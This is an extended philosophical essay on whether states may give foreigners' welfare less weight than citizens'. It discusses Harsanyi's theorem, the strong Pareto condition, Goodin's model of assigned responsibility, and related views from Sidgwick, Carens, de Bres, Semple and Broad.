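1. Compare two coin tosses. In toss A, heads gives both people their middling lives and tails gives both their worst. In toss B, heads gives Claire her middling life and Diego his worst, and tails gives Diego his middling life and Claire her worst.
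2. Claire has a 50% chance of a middling life in either toss, and so does Diego. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall.
3. The outcome where both have their worst lives is worth 0. So half the value of two middling lives equals half the value of a middling life for Claire alone plus half the value of one for Diego alone. Doubling everything, the value of the two lives together is the sum of their values apart.
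4. While Diego stays at his worst, only Claire has anything at stake, so the Pareto condition makes moral value follow her utility. If a best life for Claire alone is worth k, a middling life for her alone is worth 0.5 × k. In the same way, if a best life for Diego alone is worth m, a middling life for him alone is worth 0.5 × m.

The moral value of any outcome is therefore k times Claire's utility plus m times Diego's. The numbers k and m have to be positive and add up to 1, but the proof doesn't require them to be equal. If k is 0.8 and m is 0.2, Diego's utility counts a quarter as much as Claire's. A French official who used those numbers could satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

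Economists who build on the theorem agree that equal weights need a further assumption. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, observes that Harsanyi obtained only a weighted sum, and adds anonymity to get an unweighted one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) derive a result close to classical utilitarianism, but admit they haven't shown that the weights are equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the swap test as a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Partial weighting is therefore coherent, but it gives up impartiality.

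### Zero weight and free benefits

Strict national utilitarianism also conflicts with the strong Pareto condition, under which an option is better if some people gain and nobody loses. Suppose a domestic weather service sees a cyclone heading for a foreign coast and can send a warning that would save thousands of lives and leave nobody worse off. With w at 0, the total is the same whether or not the service sends the warning, so the state has no reason to prefer sending it. The strong Pareto condition implies that sending it is better. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, states a version of Harsanyi's theorem with this condition, in which every weight is greater than zero.

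A strict nationalist could try to repair his view by using foreigners' welfare to break ties. He would then send the warning. But if sending it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of giving a citizen a mild electric shock, there would be no tie to break, and he would have to let the thousands drown. Expected utility theory includes a continuity condition, on which a small enough risk of something worse can always be worth taking for the sake of something better. His view violates this condition because it rules out taking any risk to a citizen, however small, solely to help foreigners.

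He could also deny that "everyone" in the Pareto condition includes foreigners. The theorem then can't refute him, because he has rejected one of its premises. But he has to say that sending a free warning that saves thousands of foreign lives would be no better than not sending it, and few self-described patriots would say that. Giving foreigners a weight of one in a million would avoid the problem, so the Pareto condition rules out very little beyond complete indifference to them.

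### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi also argued for impartiality with a thought experiment. In it, someone chooses a policy knowing that they are equally likely to become anyone it affects, and that they will then live that person's life with that person's tastes. A rational chooser would pick the policy with the highest average utility, which is also the one with the highest total when the number of people is fixed.

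Suppose ten citizens each gain 1 unit from a policy and ten foreigners each lose 3. The chooser's expected gain depends on what she knows about her nationality.

| What the chooser knows | Her expected gain | Her choice | Equivalent weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has an equal chance of being any of the twenty | −1 | reject | 1 |
| She is a citizen with probability 4/5 | +0.2 | accept | 1/4 |
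| She is a citizen, but she doesn't know which one | +1 | accept | 0 |
| She is a foreigner, but she doesn't know which one | −3 | reject | none |

In the second row, she has an 8% chance of being any particular citizen and a 2% chance of being any particular foreigner. The outsider weight is the ratio of the second figure to the first, here one quarter, so a state with that weight chooses like someone four times as likely to be a given citizen as a given foreigner. The last row has no equivalent because this chooser ignores citizens altogether.

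John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, to choose principles of justice for one society. Singer argues that if the veil also hid whether people lived in the United States or in Haiti, Rawls's concern for the worst off would become a concern for the worst off in the world. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls avoided this result by having separate peoples agree on international principles. He thought they would reject utilitarianism, because no people is prepared to accept hardship for another people's greater benefit. Singer replies that what governments will accept now doesn't show what they would accept if they were choosing impartially.

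Singer is right about that, but the equal chances in Harsanyi's argument already assume impartiality. A French voter will not become Spanish, and if she doubts that she should give the Spanish equal weight, she will also doubt that she should choose as though she might. The thought experiment is still useful for showing what a weight means, since some people who are comfortable with a weight of one quarter may dislike the loaded lottery it corresponds to.

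### Why the weights need a common scale

Weights on people's welfare are meaningless without a common scale. In the proof, Claire's and Diego's utilities both run from 0 to 1, but 0 and 1 mark only each person's own worst and best lives. Suppose the gap between Claire's worst and best lives is four times as large as Diego's. Then a unit of welfare counts equally for both if the weights are 0.8 for Claire and 0.2 for Diego. With equal weights, Diego's units would count four times as much as Claire's.

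Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always make the weights equal by rescaling people's utilities. A dishonest ministry could therefore announce equal weights while measuring foreigners' utility on a scale that makes it count for less. Mongin (1994) reports that Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's theorems partly for this kind of reason. Sen wanted a derivation of utilitarianism in which people's utilities have an independent basis and the weights are invariant.

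One proposal, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before summing. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive it from Harsanyi's axioms plus an impartiality axiom for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. This settles the scale, but it isn't obvious that the scale measures welfare, because it gives the same range to someone whose life could go only slightly better or worse as to someone who might be tortured.

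The swap test requires less information. We only have to be able to say when a citizen and a foreigner are equally well off, which doesn't require a unit of welfare. If Claire and Diego have the same illness, with the same symptoms and prospects, they are probably about equally badly off. If an agency would rather cure Claire only because she is French, the way it measures welfare doesn't explain that preference.

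Sen separately questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism at all, because the numbers it adds up needn't be amounts of welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, for example, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with 0. This ranking is prioritarian, since a utilitarian would consider the two distributions equally good because their total welfare is the same.

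### Carens on open borders

Giving foreigners equal weight could have large practical consequences. Joseph Carens (1987) argues in *Aliens and Citizens* that three quite different theories of justice, including utilitarianism, all support much more open borders. If immigration lowers some citizens' wages, a utilitarian has to count that against it, but other citizens may gain, and the migrants' gains count just as much as anyone's. Carens notes that most economists think free movement of labour and capital is needed to maximise total economic gains, so he doubts that citizens' losses could justify keeping people out.

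Carens admits that utilitarians have to consider more than economic gains and losses, including the wishes of citizens who want to preserve their culture. Utilitarians disagree about whether to count a racist's unhappiness at having foreign neighbours. Carens would not count it, but he thinks that even a utilitarian who did would probably favour far more immigration than rich countries allow, because millions of poor and oppressed people have so much to gain.

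His conclusion may not even need equal weights. Suppose that admitting a group of migrants raises their welfare by 40 units and reduces citizens' welfare by 5. The policy passes whenever w is above one eighth. If the real numbers are similar, a government that gave foreigners half weight would still have to open its borders much wider. It could defend tight restrictions only with a very low weight or with evidence of much larger losses to citizens. Wellman, in *The Utilitarian Case for Open Borders*, takes the second approach in part. He argues that the charge that border controls cause inefficiency, inequality and tyranny is unconvincing, partly because loosening them could also do harm. One can make that objection while giving foreigners full weight.

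### Does equal standing require equal weights?

The impartialist's argument is decisive on the equal-weight reading of equal standing, which permits only w = 1. This reading allows no exceptions, so a promise or a shared history can't justify a different weight. Critics of the argument therefore have to reject the reading.

They have some good reasons for doing so. Suppose a father has one life jacket and gives it to his own daughter, although the neighbour's daughter would benefit slightly more. He fails the swap test, since he would choose differently if the girls traded places. But we wouldn't usually conclude that he thinks the other girl is a lesser person, and he might expect her father to do the same for her. The swap test can show that someone treats two people differently, but not whether he does so out of contempt for one or duty to the other.

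Singer could accept that fathers should generally behave this way, because the world goes better when parents love their children. The father's partiality is then derived from its good effects, and his fundamental weight for the other girl is still 1. To resist this, critics have to say that he would owe his daughter something extra even if parental love did no good overall. Many people believe that about parents, but it is much less clear whether they should believe it about states.

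Carens compares citizenship in a rich country to feudal privilege, but he doesn't think that equal respect rules out every distinction between citizens and foreigners. He writes that people who cooperate in a state have special rights and obligations that outsiders don't share, and that respect for such commitments "flows naturally" from the idea of equal moral worth. He objects instead to shutting out people who want to join. He also finds a belief in moral equality in Robert Nozick's theory, which gives everyone the same natural rights and doesn't try to maximise total welfare.

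Critics can also question what the weighted total measures. Harsanyi's theorem is about which outcomes are better overall. A national utilitarian who says the world is worse when foreigners have the good lives and citizens the bad ones does seem to think that foreigners matter less. But another might agree that the two worlds are equally good and use the formula only to decide what his own state should do. The father can likewise admit that it would be just as bad for the other girl to drown. Defenders of national weights add that a fair swap would also exchange the deciding states, so that Spain favours the Spanish just as France favours the French.

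## National priority as a way of serving everyone

Singer accepts parents' partiality because children do better when their parents love them. National priority might be justified in the same way, if people everywhere do better when each state looks after its own citizens.

### Sidgwick's two ideals

In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Sidgwick contrasted two ideals of what a government is for. Under the national ideal, each government has the right and duty to promote the interests of a particular group of people who share a nationality. It must not attack or encroach on other states, but it decides whether to admit foreigners and their goods solely by the effect on its own people. Under the cosmopolitan ideal, a government's job is to keep order in the territory it governs for historical reasons, without deciding who may live there or reserving the land's natural advantages for one part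 of the human race.

Sidgwick called the cosmopolitan ideal "perhaps the ideal of the future", but he defended some limits on immigration in the meantime. He thought patriotic feeling was still indispensable to social wellbeing because the feeling of common humanity was too weak to replace it. Completely free immigration might therefore produce populations with nothing to hold them together. He also feared that a constant inflow of people with different moral habits and religions would make it harder for governments to promote culture, and that people brought up under other institutions might bring corruption and disorder into a well-ordered state.

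These limits were narrow. Sidgwick held that a state could restrict immigration if immigration threatened to materially harm the nation's cohesion or the quality of its civilised life. Otherwise, he expected it to benefit the receiving country by bringing skills in which other countries excelled, and to spread knowledge and sympathy among nations. He also denied that a state with large areas of empty land had an absolute right to keep foreigners out.

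Sidgwick concluded that a strict duty to admit all immigrants would not be in the interest of humanity at large, which makes his argument one of derived partiality. The argument has a gap, because the harms he lists all fall on the receiving countries. He doesn't estimate what the people they turn away would lose, although those losses count in full by his own standard.

Sidgwick had stated that standard earlier in the same chapter, writing that the ultimate test of right conduct, for a state as for an individual, is the happiness of everyone its actions affect. He called the view that a state's own interest is its paramount end "essentially immoral". To explain why governments should nevertheless spend most of their effort at home, he quoted the legal philosopher John Austin, a follower of Bentham. Austin argued that utility itself requires each person to attend mostly to his own interests,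 so that he doesn't habitually neglect what he knows accurately to pursue what he knows imperfectly. In *What's Special about the State?* (2011), the philosopher Helena de Bres quotes a classic version of this argument from the eighteenth-century theologian William Paley, who thought that a man who left his own business to manage his neighbour's would do so with less "knowledge, conveniency, and success".

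Austin added that we must never pursue our own good by means inconsistent with the general good. Sidgwick insisted on this, writing that when the interest of a part conflicts with the interest of the whole, the part must give way, and that on this "no compromise is possible". So Austin's argument can help a government decide where to direct its attention, but it can't justify a policy that the government knows will raise its citizens' welfare by 10 units and lower foreigners' welfare by 30. The government knows both effects, so rejecting the policy wouldn't mean neglecting what it knows for what it doesn't know.

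Sidgwick thought such conflicts would be uncommon, since it is usually in a state's interest to follow the rules of international duty as long as its neighbours do. However, he meant this only for dealings with "civilised" and well-ordered states. He implied that conquest might otherwise be right, either to end disorder for the conquered people's own good or to replace a lower civilisation with a higher one. Counting everyone's welfare equally gave little protection to people whose lives he misjudged, because any argument that derives a policy from its effects on everyone depends on judging those effects correctly.

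### Seven ways in which foreigners get better treatment

Nearly a century later, Robert Goodin worked out the fullest version of derived national partiality in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He began by questioning the assumption that treating compatriots specially means treating them especially well. Using the law as a rough guide to our settled moral convictions, he compared what a state may do to foreigners under international law with what it may do to its citizens under domestic public law. He found seven ways in which a state has to treat foreigners better than its own citizens.

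| What a state may do to its citizens | What it may not do to foreigners |
|---|---|
| Take their property for public use, with compensation, even if it is abroad | Take similar property on the same terms, even if it is passing through the country |
| Conscript them, even if they live abroad | Conscript them, even if they live in the country |
| Tax them, even if they live abroad | Tax them on what they earn abroad while living there |
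| Dam or divert a river inside its territory, to the disadvantage of citizens downstream | Do the same to a river that crosses the border, to the disadvantage of foreigners downstream |
| Allow factory fumes that damage their health or property | Allow fumes that do similar damage across the border |
| Set an arbitrarily low limit on what manufacturers must pay for harming them | Apply that limit to harm across the border |
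| Treat them more or less as it pleases | Treat those on its territory worse than an international minimum standard |

If Britain needed a ship to supply its troops in the South Atlantic, it could requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but not a Dutch ship in British waters. American law at the time limited the liability of nuclear operators to $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had spread radioactive pollution to Canada, international law would not have applied that limit to the Canadians' claims.

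Some of these rules have exceptions. Extreme emergencies can change what a state may requisition, and the United States has conscripted permanent residents who weren't citizens. Goodin took the last example largely from a 1955 treatise, and human rights treaties have since restricted what states may do to their own people. He also agreed that states owe their citizens many things they don't owe foreigners, such as protection abroad and a minimum of basic necessities. Foreigners usually can't vote, and American states could once bar them from working as dentists, architects or pool hall operators. Goodin didn't try to decide whether citizens or foreigners do better overall, because he needed only to show that the pattern is mixed.

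Ordinary moral judgement follows a similar pattern to international law. This helps answer the objection that international law protects foreigners because their governments can retaliate, and so tells us little about morality. In *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm*, Christian Barry observes that people generally think a rich country may pay for a small road improvement even if the money could save hundreds of lives abroad through clean water, but may not dump toxic waste in another country's water supply, even to prevent much larger health problems at home. Barry concludes that common moral thinking has no fixed exchange rate between the interests of locals and outsiders.

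This is awkward for anyone who wants to express national priority as a single number. Suppose a factory can direct its smoke to do either 10 units of damage at home or 20 units across the border. If w is 1/4, the foreign damage counts as only 5 units, so the state should send the smoke across the border. But in Goodin's example, the state may let the smoke harm its own people but not people across the border.

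### Magnifiers, multipliers and clubs

One of two common ideas Goodin considered is that a special relationship magnifies duties we already have to everybody. Letting anyone starve is wrong, for instance, but letting a compatriot starve might be worse. Giving outsiders a weight below 1 has this effect. But a magnifier should also strengthen the duty not to harm compatriots, and in the seven examples that duty is weaker.

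A special relationship might instead create new duties. I have no general duty to let a particular man live in my house, but I have a duty to let him once we sign a lease. This could explain why a state has to provide for its citizens in ways it doesn't have to provide for foreigners, but not why the state may poison its citizens' air, because new duties shouldn't cancel old ones.

Goodin then tried to defend both ideas by pointing out that special duties are mutual. If my compatriots have special duties to help me, I have special duties to help them, which may include paying taxes and serving in the military. A foreigner doesn't get this help, so he owes neither. Goodin found this convincing for taxes and conscription, but he thought it would take a long and imaginative story to show that people can also fairly be asked to accept polluted air and low compensation in return for the benefits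 of membership.

This rescue turns the nation into a mutual-benefit society, a club whose members put up with burdens because they gain more from one another's contributions. Outsiders don't contribute, so the club may not burden them and need not help them. But actual citizenship doesn't depend on contributions. Many countries deny full membership benefits to foreign workers who have contributed to the economy for years. And states support citizens with severe disabilities from birth who will always receive more than they contribute. A consistent club would admit the foreign workers and expel the disabled citizens. Goodin thinks it is good that states don't expel them, and he is surely right.

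Defenders of the club can reply that checking everyone's contributions would be expensive, so citizenship might serve as a cheap approximation. Goodin grants this, but says the exceptions he describes are easy to spot and a real club would correct for them. Defenders can also reply that the club provides insurance. Goodin says people born healthy have no reason to insure themselves against being born disabled, but couples planning to have children do have a reason to insure against having a disabled child. This reply is better than he allows, but it still makes a disabled person's support depend on what other people were willing to buy, so someone whose parents had refused to join the scheme would have no claim.

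### Assigned responsibility

Goodin proposes that special duties are general duties that we have shared out. Everyone has a duty to help everyone else, but the work often goes better if particular people take responsibility for particular parts of it.

He imagines a swimmer drowning in front of a beach with hundreds of people on it. Nobody is obviously closer or a stronger swimmer than the others. If they all rush into the water, they will get in one another's way, and several people may drown instead of one. If the beach has a lifeguard, the rescue is her job. We may have chosen her because she swims well, but her special responsibility comes from the appointment. If she is incompetent, we should appoint somebody else, and if her incompetence is clear and gross, the bystanders shouldn't wait for her.

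Hospitals do something similar when they give each patient a particular doctor. A hospital with fifty patients could have every doctor divide his time equally among them, but the patients would be worse off because no doctor would know any of them well. The doctor's special duty to his own patients doesn't imply that they matter more than the patients in the next ward.

On Goodin's account, borders likewise match each person with a state responsible for protecting her and promoting her interests. It doesn't much matter that borders came about mostly through accidents and conventions. Shared language or feeling can be a good reason to draw a border in one place rather than another, just as swimming ability is a good reason to choose a lifeguard, but it isn't the source of the duty.

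This explains the seven examples better than the view that shared nationality magnifies duties. Each state is responsible for its own people, so a foreign state wrongs them if it injures them, but usually not if it merely fails to help them. A state may ask its citizens to make sacrifices as part of arrangements that benefit them over time, which it doesn't have with foreigners. It must still treat foreign residents decently, even where it treats its own citizens badly, because the general duty to everyone continues after states have divided up responsibility for people.

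The account is weakest on the pollution example, which it explains only if the citizens who breathe the fumes get something in return. If a government lets factories poison a poor district for the benefit of a rich one, the poor district's residents have good reason to say that the government isn't doing its job of protecting them. Under Goodin's model, the government would be acting wrongly, even though the law he relied on might permit this.

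### People without a protector

The assigned-responsibility model and the club model have quite different consequences for people whom no state protects. A club has no reason to admit refugees who will take more from it than they contribute, and it would wrong its members by admitting them. On Goodin's model, refugees and stateless people are like a hospital patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list. All the doctors are then responsible for treating him, and none may refuse on the grounds that he is someone else's patient.

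When a patient has no assigned doctor, it isn't clear which doctor should act first. Goodin concedes that states together have a duty to give a refugee a home, but that no single state has to. Each state is then free to wait for the others, much as bystanders do when there is no lifeguard. The natural remedy is to assign responsibility for refugees too, for instance by giving each state a quota.

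His one firm conclusion is that a state may press its own citizens' claims only because everyone else also has a state to press theirs. It is wrong for a state to press those claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no state. The comparison between governments and lawyers therefore supports national priority only while the other side has competent representation.

Many people's states are too poor to protect them. Goodin compares each state's responsibilities with its resources. If a state has to care for many more people than its resources allow, the division of labour has gone wrong, and other states should either help it or change the arrangement. Similarly, if the lifeguard at one beach has no float and the lifeguard at another has ten, the second shouldn't refuse to share on the grounds that she looks after her own swimmers.

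Critics pointed out that redrawing the arrangement might mean letting a poor state become a rich state's colony. Goodin replied that this would follow only if the people of the poor state had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power served them instead of exploiting them. He suggested that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd probably doubts that one of these conditions holds. His reply is reasonable, and a better safeguard than anything in Sidgwick's remarks on conquest. But it still makes the case against colonialism depend on its effects, and some opponents of colonialism think that foreign rule wrongs people even when it serves them well.

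Another worry is what this view requires of individuals. Well-off Swedish parents know that the state will feed their children if they don't, while some starving children abroad have no one to feed them. If responsibility passes to others whenever a protector fails, perhaps the parents should send all their food abroad and leave their own children to the state. Goodin avoids this conclusion by saying that we don't necessarily have to do all the work ourselves, and that one of our more important duties is to press our governments to act together. In practice, the parents should feed their children and vote for a better aid policy.

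Goodin started from the common belief that fellow citizens come first, but came to doubt most of it after applying the assigned-responsibility model. He concluded that in the present world it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to give priority to compatriots.

### A state as more than a device

Goodin described borders as "merely useful devices" for matching people with protectors. De Bres thinks this wording is unfortunate and needlessly annoys people. She quotes the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, who says that treating citizenship as an administrative device misdescribes its worth, just as it would be crass to treat friendship only as a means to the greater good.

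Her own argument for duties of distributive justice within the state is also utilitarian. She first asks whether the relationship between fellow citizens makes people's lives go better overall, and then what duties people within that relationship should have. On this view, special duties are secondary principles, much like the habits in Hare's two-level utilitarianism, and people should live by them because their general acceptance does the most good over the long term.

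A relationship can be good for people without being a means to something else. Jeff McMahan makes this point about love in *The Limits of National Partiality*. Love is part of a good life as well as a cause of one, and it can't be impartial, because someone who loved everybody would lose a loved one every day, which nobody could bear. McMahan thinks that even the people who now suffer most from a lack of love would prefer a world where each of us is specially loved by a few people to one where everybody cares equally about everybody. A utilitarian can count all this as welfare. It is much less certain that citizenship is good for people in a similar way, since most citizens never meet. De Bres relies more on what people can do through a state, above all govern themselves.

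De Bres argues that full democratic control requires political communities smaller than the whole human race, though some regional or global democracy might supplement them. A world state might end wars between countries, but it would also concentrate so much power that people would fight over it, and whoever won might become a tyrant. We also know very little about how radical alternatives to states would work, which de Bres takes as a reason to reform the present system rather than replace it. She admits it would be surprising if the world had happened to choose the best possible arrangement in 1648, the conventional date for the birth of the modern state system, but her argument needs to show only that reform is a better bet than revolution.

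Secondary principles also generate duties to foreigners. In her doctoral thesis, *Globalizing utilitarianism*, De Bres (2007) separated three aims: bringing everyone up to a decent minimum level of welfare, treating people fairly, and making people more equal for its own sake. She found the utilitarian case for global equality as such weak at present, but thought that utilitarians should pursue decency and fairness across borders. Her later article lists several ways rich countries could help besides giving cash or food: sharing technology, changing their trade policies, admitting more workers and dealing with poor countries' debts.

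### What governments can predict

Austin's argument from knowledge has a modern counterpart in policy analysis. In *Everybody to Count for One?*, Noel Semple (2019) asks whose welfare analysts should include when they compare policies. The narrowest answer that still treats everyone it includes impartially would count only the living people whom the government rules. The widest would give equal weight to every being that has welfare, including foreigners, animals and future generations.

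Semple distinguishes the ethical ideal from the procedure that human analysts should use. Equal weights for everyone may be the right ideal, but the procedure has to allow for analysts' mistakes, which are more likely when the people affected are very different from the government making the prediction. An analyst who includes foreigners may therefore mispredict the effects on them, but excluding them is also an error because it leaves out people who matter. Semple looks for a rule that minimizes the total error from both sources. In the published version (2022), he concludes that the procedure should be more parochial than the ideal.

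A government should be cautious about unreliable forecasts, because if it chooses the projects with the highest forecasts, it will tend to choose those whose forecasts were too high. The less reliable the forecasts, the further the results will tend to fall short. If an agency finds that its past projects abroad produced a third of the welfare it had forecast, it should treat a new forecast of 30 units as 10.

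Multiplying by one third gives the same result as setting w at 1/3, but the agency is correcting its forecast and giving full weight to the 10 units it expects. Unlike a national utilitarian's weight, the correction depends on how accurate the agency's past forecasts were, not on people's nationality. The same agency might need a correction of one half for a remote district at home and none for a neighbouring country with excellent statistics. If it had underestimated the harm that its policies did abroad, it would have to multiply that harm by more than 1.

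Leaving foreigners out altogether amounts to forecasting that a policy will have no effect on them. If a government is planning a dam just upstream of a border, that forecast is almost certainly wrong, and even a rough estimate would be better. The government could also ask its neighbour, which may know what would happen to its farmers. Semple's argument is strongest for small and uncertain effects on distant people, where an analyst has little idea whether a policy will help or hurt.

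Local knowledge matters less for some kinds of help than for others. Reforming another country's courts takes a good deal of it, but knowing that the country's children need vaccines takes much less. A government that lacks local knowledge can also pay people who have it.

### How much priority is left

Derived partiality is harder to accept once one asks how much partiality it permits. Suppose that a unit of welfare costs $100 to produce in a rich country and $20 in a poor one, as in the earlier example. The rich country's government understands its own people better and will waste some of what it spends abroad. If it wastes half, a unit of welfare abroad costs $40. If it wastes three quarters, a unit costs $80, which is still cheaper than at home. The government's better knowledge of its own citizens justifies spending the money on them only if the government would waste more than four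 fifths of it abroad.

These numbers are invented, and the true ones will differ between programmes. But the poorer the foreigners are, the more knowledge the argument requires. Redistribution within countries isn't a substitute for transfers between them, since it does little to reduce global inequality.

The main reply is that the feasible alternatives are worse. Barry suggests, for example, that a world in which each government makes trade policy only for its own citizens may do more for people everywhere than any alternative that could actually work. Whether this is true depends on the policy. If countries open their markets because their own consumers gain, foreign producers gain too. But if they pay their farmers to overproduce and this ruins farmers in poor countries, national priority benefits some people at others' expense.

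David Wiens gives a more specific reason for caution. He argues that rulers have reason to help their country develop when they depend on their citizens' cooperation, and that some cosmopolitan arrangements, including international redistribution, can stifle development by weakening that dependence. For example, a ruler who can pay his army with foreign money has less need of prosperous taxpayers. If Wiens is right, transfers meant to help people can weaken their state's reason to protect them.

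This is a serious objection to some ways of helping, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Letting a foreign nurse work in a rich country's hospital doesn't fund her ruler's army, and neither does cutting the pollution that drifts into her country. A rich state could also spend several times as much on people abroad while keeping its own parliament and schools, so the choice is rarely between the world as it is and a world government.

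De Bres thinks Goodin's conclusion about what is "ordinarily" wrong was too strong, because states can't function without favouring their citizens to some degree. In her view, if the state system is worth keeping, governments should ordinarily go on favouring them, but "the extent and content of that priority" ought to change. She seems right about the daily work of government. A Danish school inspector shouldn't stop work each morning to ask whether a school in Malawi needs her more. Goodin's claim is more plausible for the decisions that determine how much money, trade and migration cross the border, which a government could get badly wrong even if its officials rightly put citizens first in their daily work.

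Fausto Corvino (2015), in *Cosmopolitan Utilitarianism and the Problem of Local Inaction in a Globalized World*, describes a case that combines the two kinds of decision. A car company plans to close its plant in Old City, in a rich country, and open one in New City, in a poor country. A thousand workers in Old City would lose their jobs and half their standard of living, but savings and unemployment benefits would keep their lives decent. A thousand people in New City who now live on the edge of starvation, with no help from their state, would get work and be able to send their children to school. The mayor of Old City can keep the plant by giving the company a subsidy from a federal fund. If he doesn't use the money, the city loses it.

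If everyone's welfare counts equally, the mayor should do nothing. Suppose each worker in Old City would lose 10 units of welfare and each in New City would gain 50. He could then justify the subsidy only by giving outsiders' welfare less than one fifth the weight of residents' welfare. Corvino objects that a theory that requires an elected official to stand by contradicts his mandate and will leave the public morally confused. The mayor would probably find it hard to explain his reasoning to the workers.

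A defender of derived partiality would do better to propose a rule than to tell each mayor to add up the world's welfare. If every rich city used such funds to keep its factories, poor cities would hardly ever get one. So the rich country, or an agreement between countries, should forbid the subsidies and let mayors spend the money on retraining their workers. The mayor could then do everything the rules allow for his city. But if nobody has made such a rule, the state that should protect New City's poor isn't doing so, and Goodin's model gives the mayor no clear right to act as if it were. Sidgwick's principle that the part must give way to the whole then implies that he should let the plant go.

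### A procedure and not a lower weight

Even if derived partiality justifies a good deal of national priority, it doesn't justify giving foreigners' welfare a lower weight. The argument that states may follow a procedure that favours their citizens relies on counting everyone equally. Hinsch (2001) makes a similar point about distributive justice. There are strong reasons to have separate peoples with their own resources and political independence. They can provide local public goods efficiently, and people take better care of land when it belongs to somebody in particular. Hinsch notes that these reasons are compatible with applying principles of distribution to the whole world.

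In *The Unity of Mankind and the Plurality of States*, János Kis starts from the premise that only individual human beings have moral standing in their own right, and that states get their status from what they do for individuals. A division of the world into states is acceptable, on his view, only if it passes a test of equal concern for everyone. Kis thinks such a division can pass, because equal concern may require different things of a government at home and abroad. He also holds that states have obligations of distributive justice beyond their borders, though weaker ones than they have within them.

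Derived partiality gives foreigners a fundamental weight of 1, so it satisfies the equal-weight reading, the most demanding of the four on the question of weights. This helps people who want both states and equal standing. If a patient abroad asks why another country's health service didn't treat her, it can give an answer in which her welfare counts as much as anyone's. But that answer is true only if the division of labour serves people like her, and it probably doesn't if she has no functioning health service of her own.

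Justifying national priority by its benefits to everyone may not give national utilitarians what they want. Many patriots believe they would owe their compatriots something extra even if the world were no better off for it. Ypi (2008) argues that those who defend favouritism towards compatriots in matters of equality have confused motivation with principle. People may make sacrifices more readily for their compatriots, and a sensible government will plan for this, as Sidgwick did, but it doesn't follow that compatriots have a stronger claim. Ypi thinks that states are necessary for achieving equality across the world, and that loyalty to a state can therefore serve a cosmopolitan principle. A patriot could reply that his loyalty is a response to what he and his compatriots have shared, and not just a feeling for a government to use.

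The derived view also has an internal problem. The finance ministry in the earlier example gives foreigners a weight of one quarter only because the whole world does better this way. Suppose it is certain that citizens would gain 10 units from a policy and foreigners would lose 30. Under its rule, it should go ahead. If it does, it knowingly makes the world worse by following a rule whose only purpose was to make the world better. If it makes an exception, it will have to make one whenever it is equally certain, and the rule will apply only in doubtful cases.

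The best reply is that officials are often certain when they shouldn't be, especially when an exception would be convenient. That is a good reason for a ministry to follow its rule strictly when it is tempted to make exceptions that favour its own side. Here the exception would leave its own citizens 10 units worse off, so the ministry is tempted to keep the rule. A government that overrides a national rule to benefit foreigners may still be mistaken, but it is unlikely to be deceiving itself out of self-interest.

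If the aim is to serve everyone, it would be strange to give foreigners a quarter of the weight in every decision, because national priority should extend only as far as the reasons for it. A government might leave a well-run neighbour's schools alone, count damage from its own smoke at full weight on both sides of the border, and pay for vaccines wherever children lack them. A nationalist who wants one lower weight for all foreigners, in good states and failed ones alike, has to defend it on grounds other than the good it does for everyone.

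## One rule for all nations: each counts its own people more

A nationalist who thinks that states owe their own people more, even if the world is no better off for it, can still treat all nations alike by proposing one rule for every state. Let W_k be the change in welfare that a policy brings to the people of state k. Under this rule, state k should choose the policy with the highest value of

V_k = W_k + w × (the total change in welfare of all other peoples)

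and every state should use the same w, somewhere below 1. France then gives French welfare full weight and Spanish welfare a weight of w, while Spain does the reverse.

The rule that each state should count its own people more is agent-relative, so it gives France a reason to look after the French that Spain doesn't have. But if all states shared the aim of a world in which every people has a state that looks after it, that aim could require France to neglect the French if doing so led two other states to stop neglecting their own people. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who only wanted people to look after their friends should neglect his own friends whenever he could do more for other people's friendships.

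### The Englishman and the German

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad described this structure in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), while defending egoism against a charge of self-contradiction. G. E. Moore had argued that egoists must regard each person's good as the only good, which is absurd if there is more than one person. Broad replied that an egoist can admit that another person's happiness is as good as his own and deny only that he has a duty to produce it. Giving each person a different ultimate end involves no contradiction, and neither would giving each state a different one. A French minister can therefore agree that a Spanish child's recovery is as good as a French child's and still think that only the French child is his responsibility.

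Broad described egoism as grossly immoral by the standards of common sense. He called common-sense morality "self-referential altruism". It is altruistic because it often requires people to make sacrifices for others, and self-referential because how much I owe someone depends on their relationship to me. He pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with parents, children and benefactors in the innermost one, and people and animals to whom we owe only "common humanity" in the outermost.

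Broad's main example was the duty to give one's life for one's country. An Englishman may have to die for England but not for Germany, and the reverse is true for a German. Writing during the Second World War, Broad said that the saner citizens of both countries accepted that their enemies had the same duty to their own country, even during the fighting. He thought this agreement suggested a real obligation and not just a prejudice in favour of one's own side. But he didn't think the nation had to be the favoured group. For the Greeks and Romans it had been the city, and he thought it might in future be a class.

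On Broad's definition, I have a more urgent obligation to A than to B if I should secure some minimum for A before I begin to consider B. The higher the minimum, the more urgent the obligation. A poor state that followed this definition might spend everything on its own people, but a rich state would have to start considering foreigners once all its citizens had passed the minimum. Under the weighting formula with a fixed w, the discount on foreigners' welfare stays the same however rich the citizens become.

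Broad also offered a way to explain the common-sense view without accepting it. Suppose some societies taught people to sacrifice themselves for their own group, others for everybody, and others not at all. After long conflict, the first type would probably have conquered or impressed the rest, so most people would now find limited altruism obvious whether or not it was correct. He repeated this argument in *Self and others* (1971) and concluded that common sense's rejection of impartial ethics is not a decisive objection to it.

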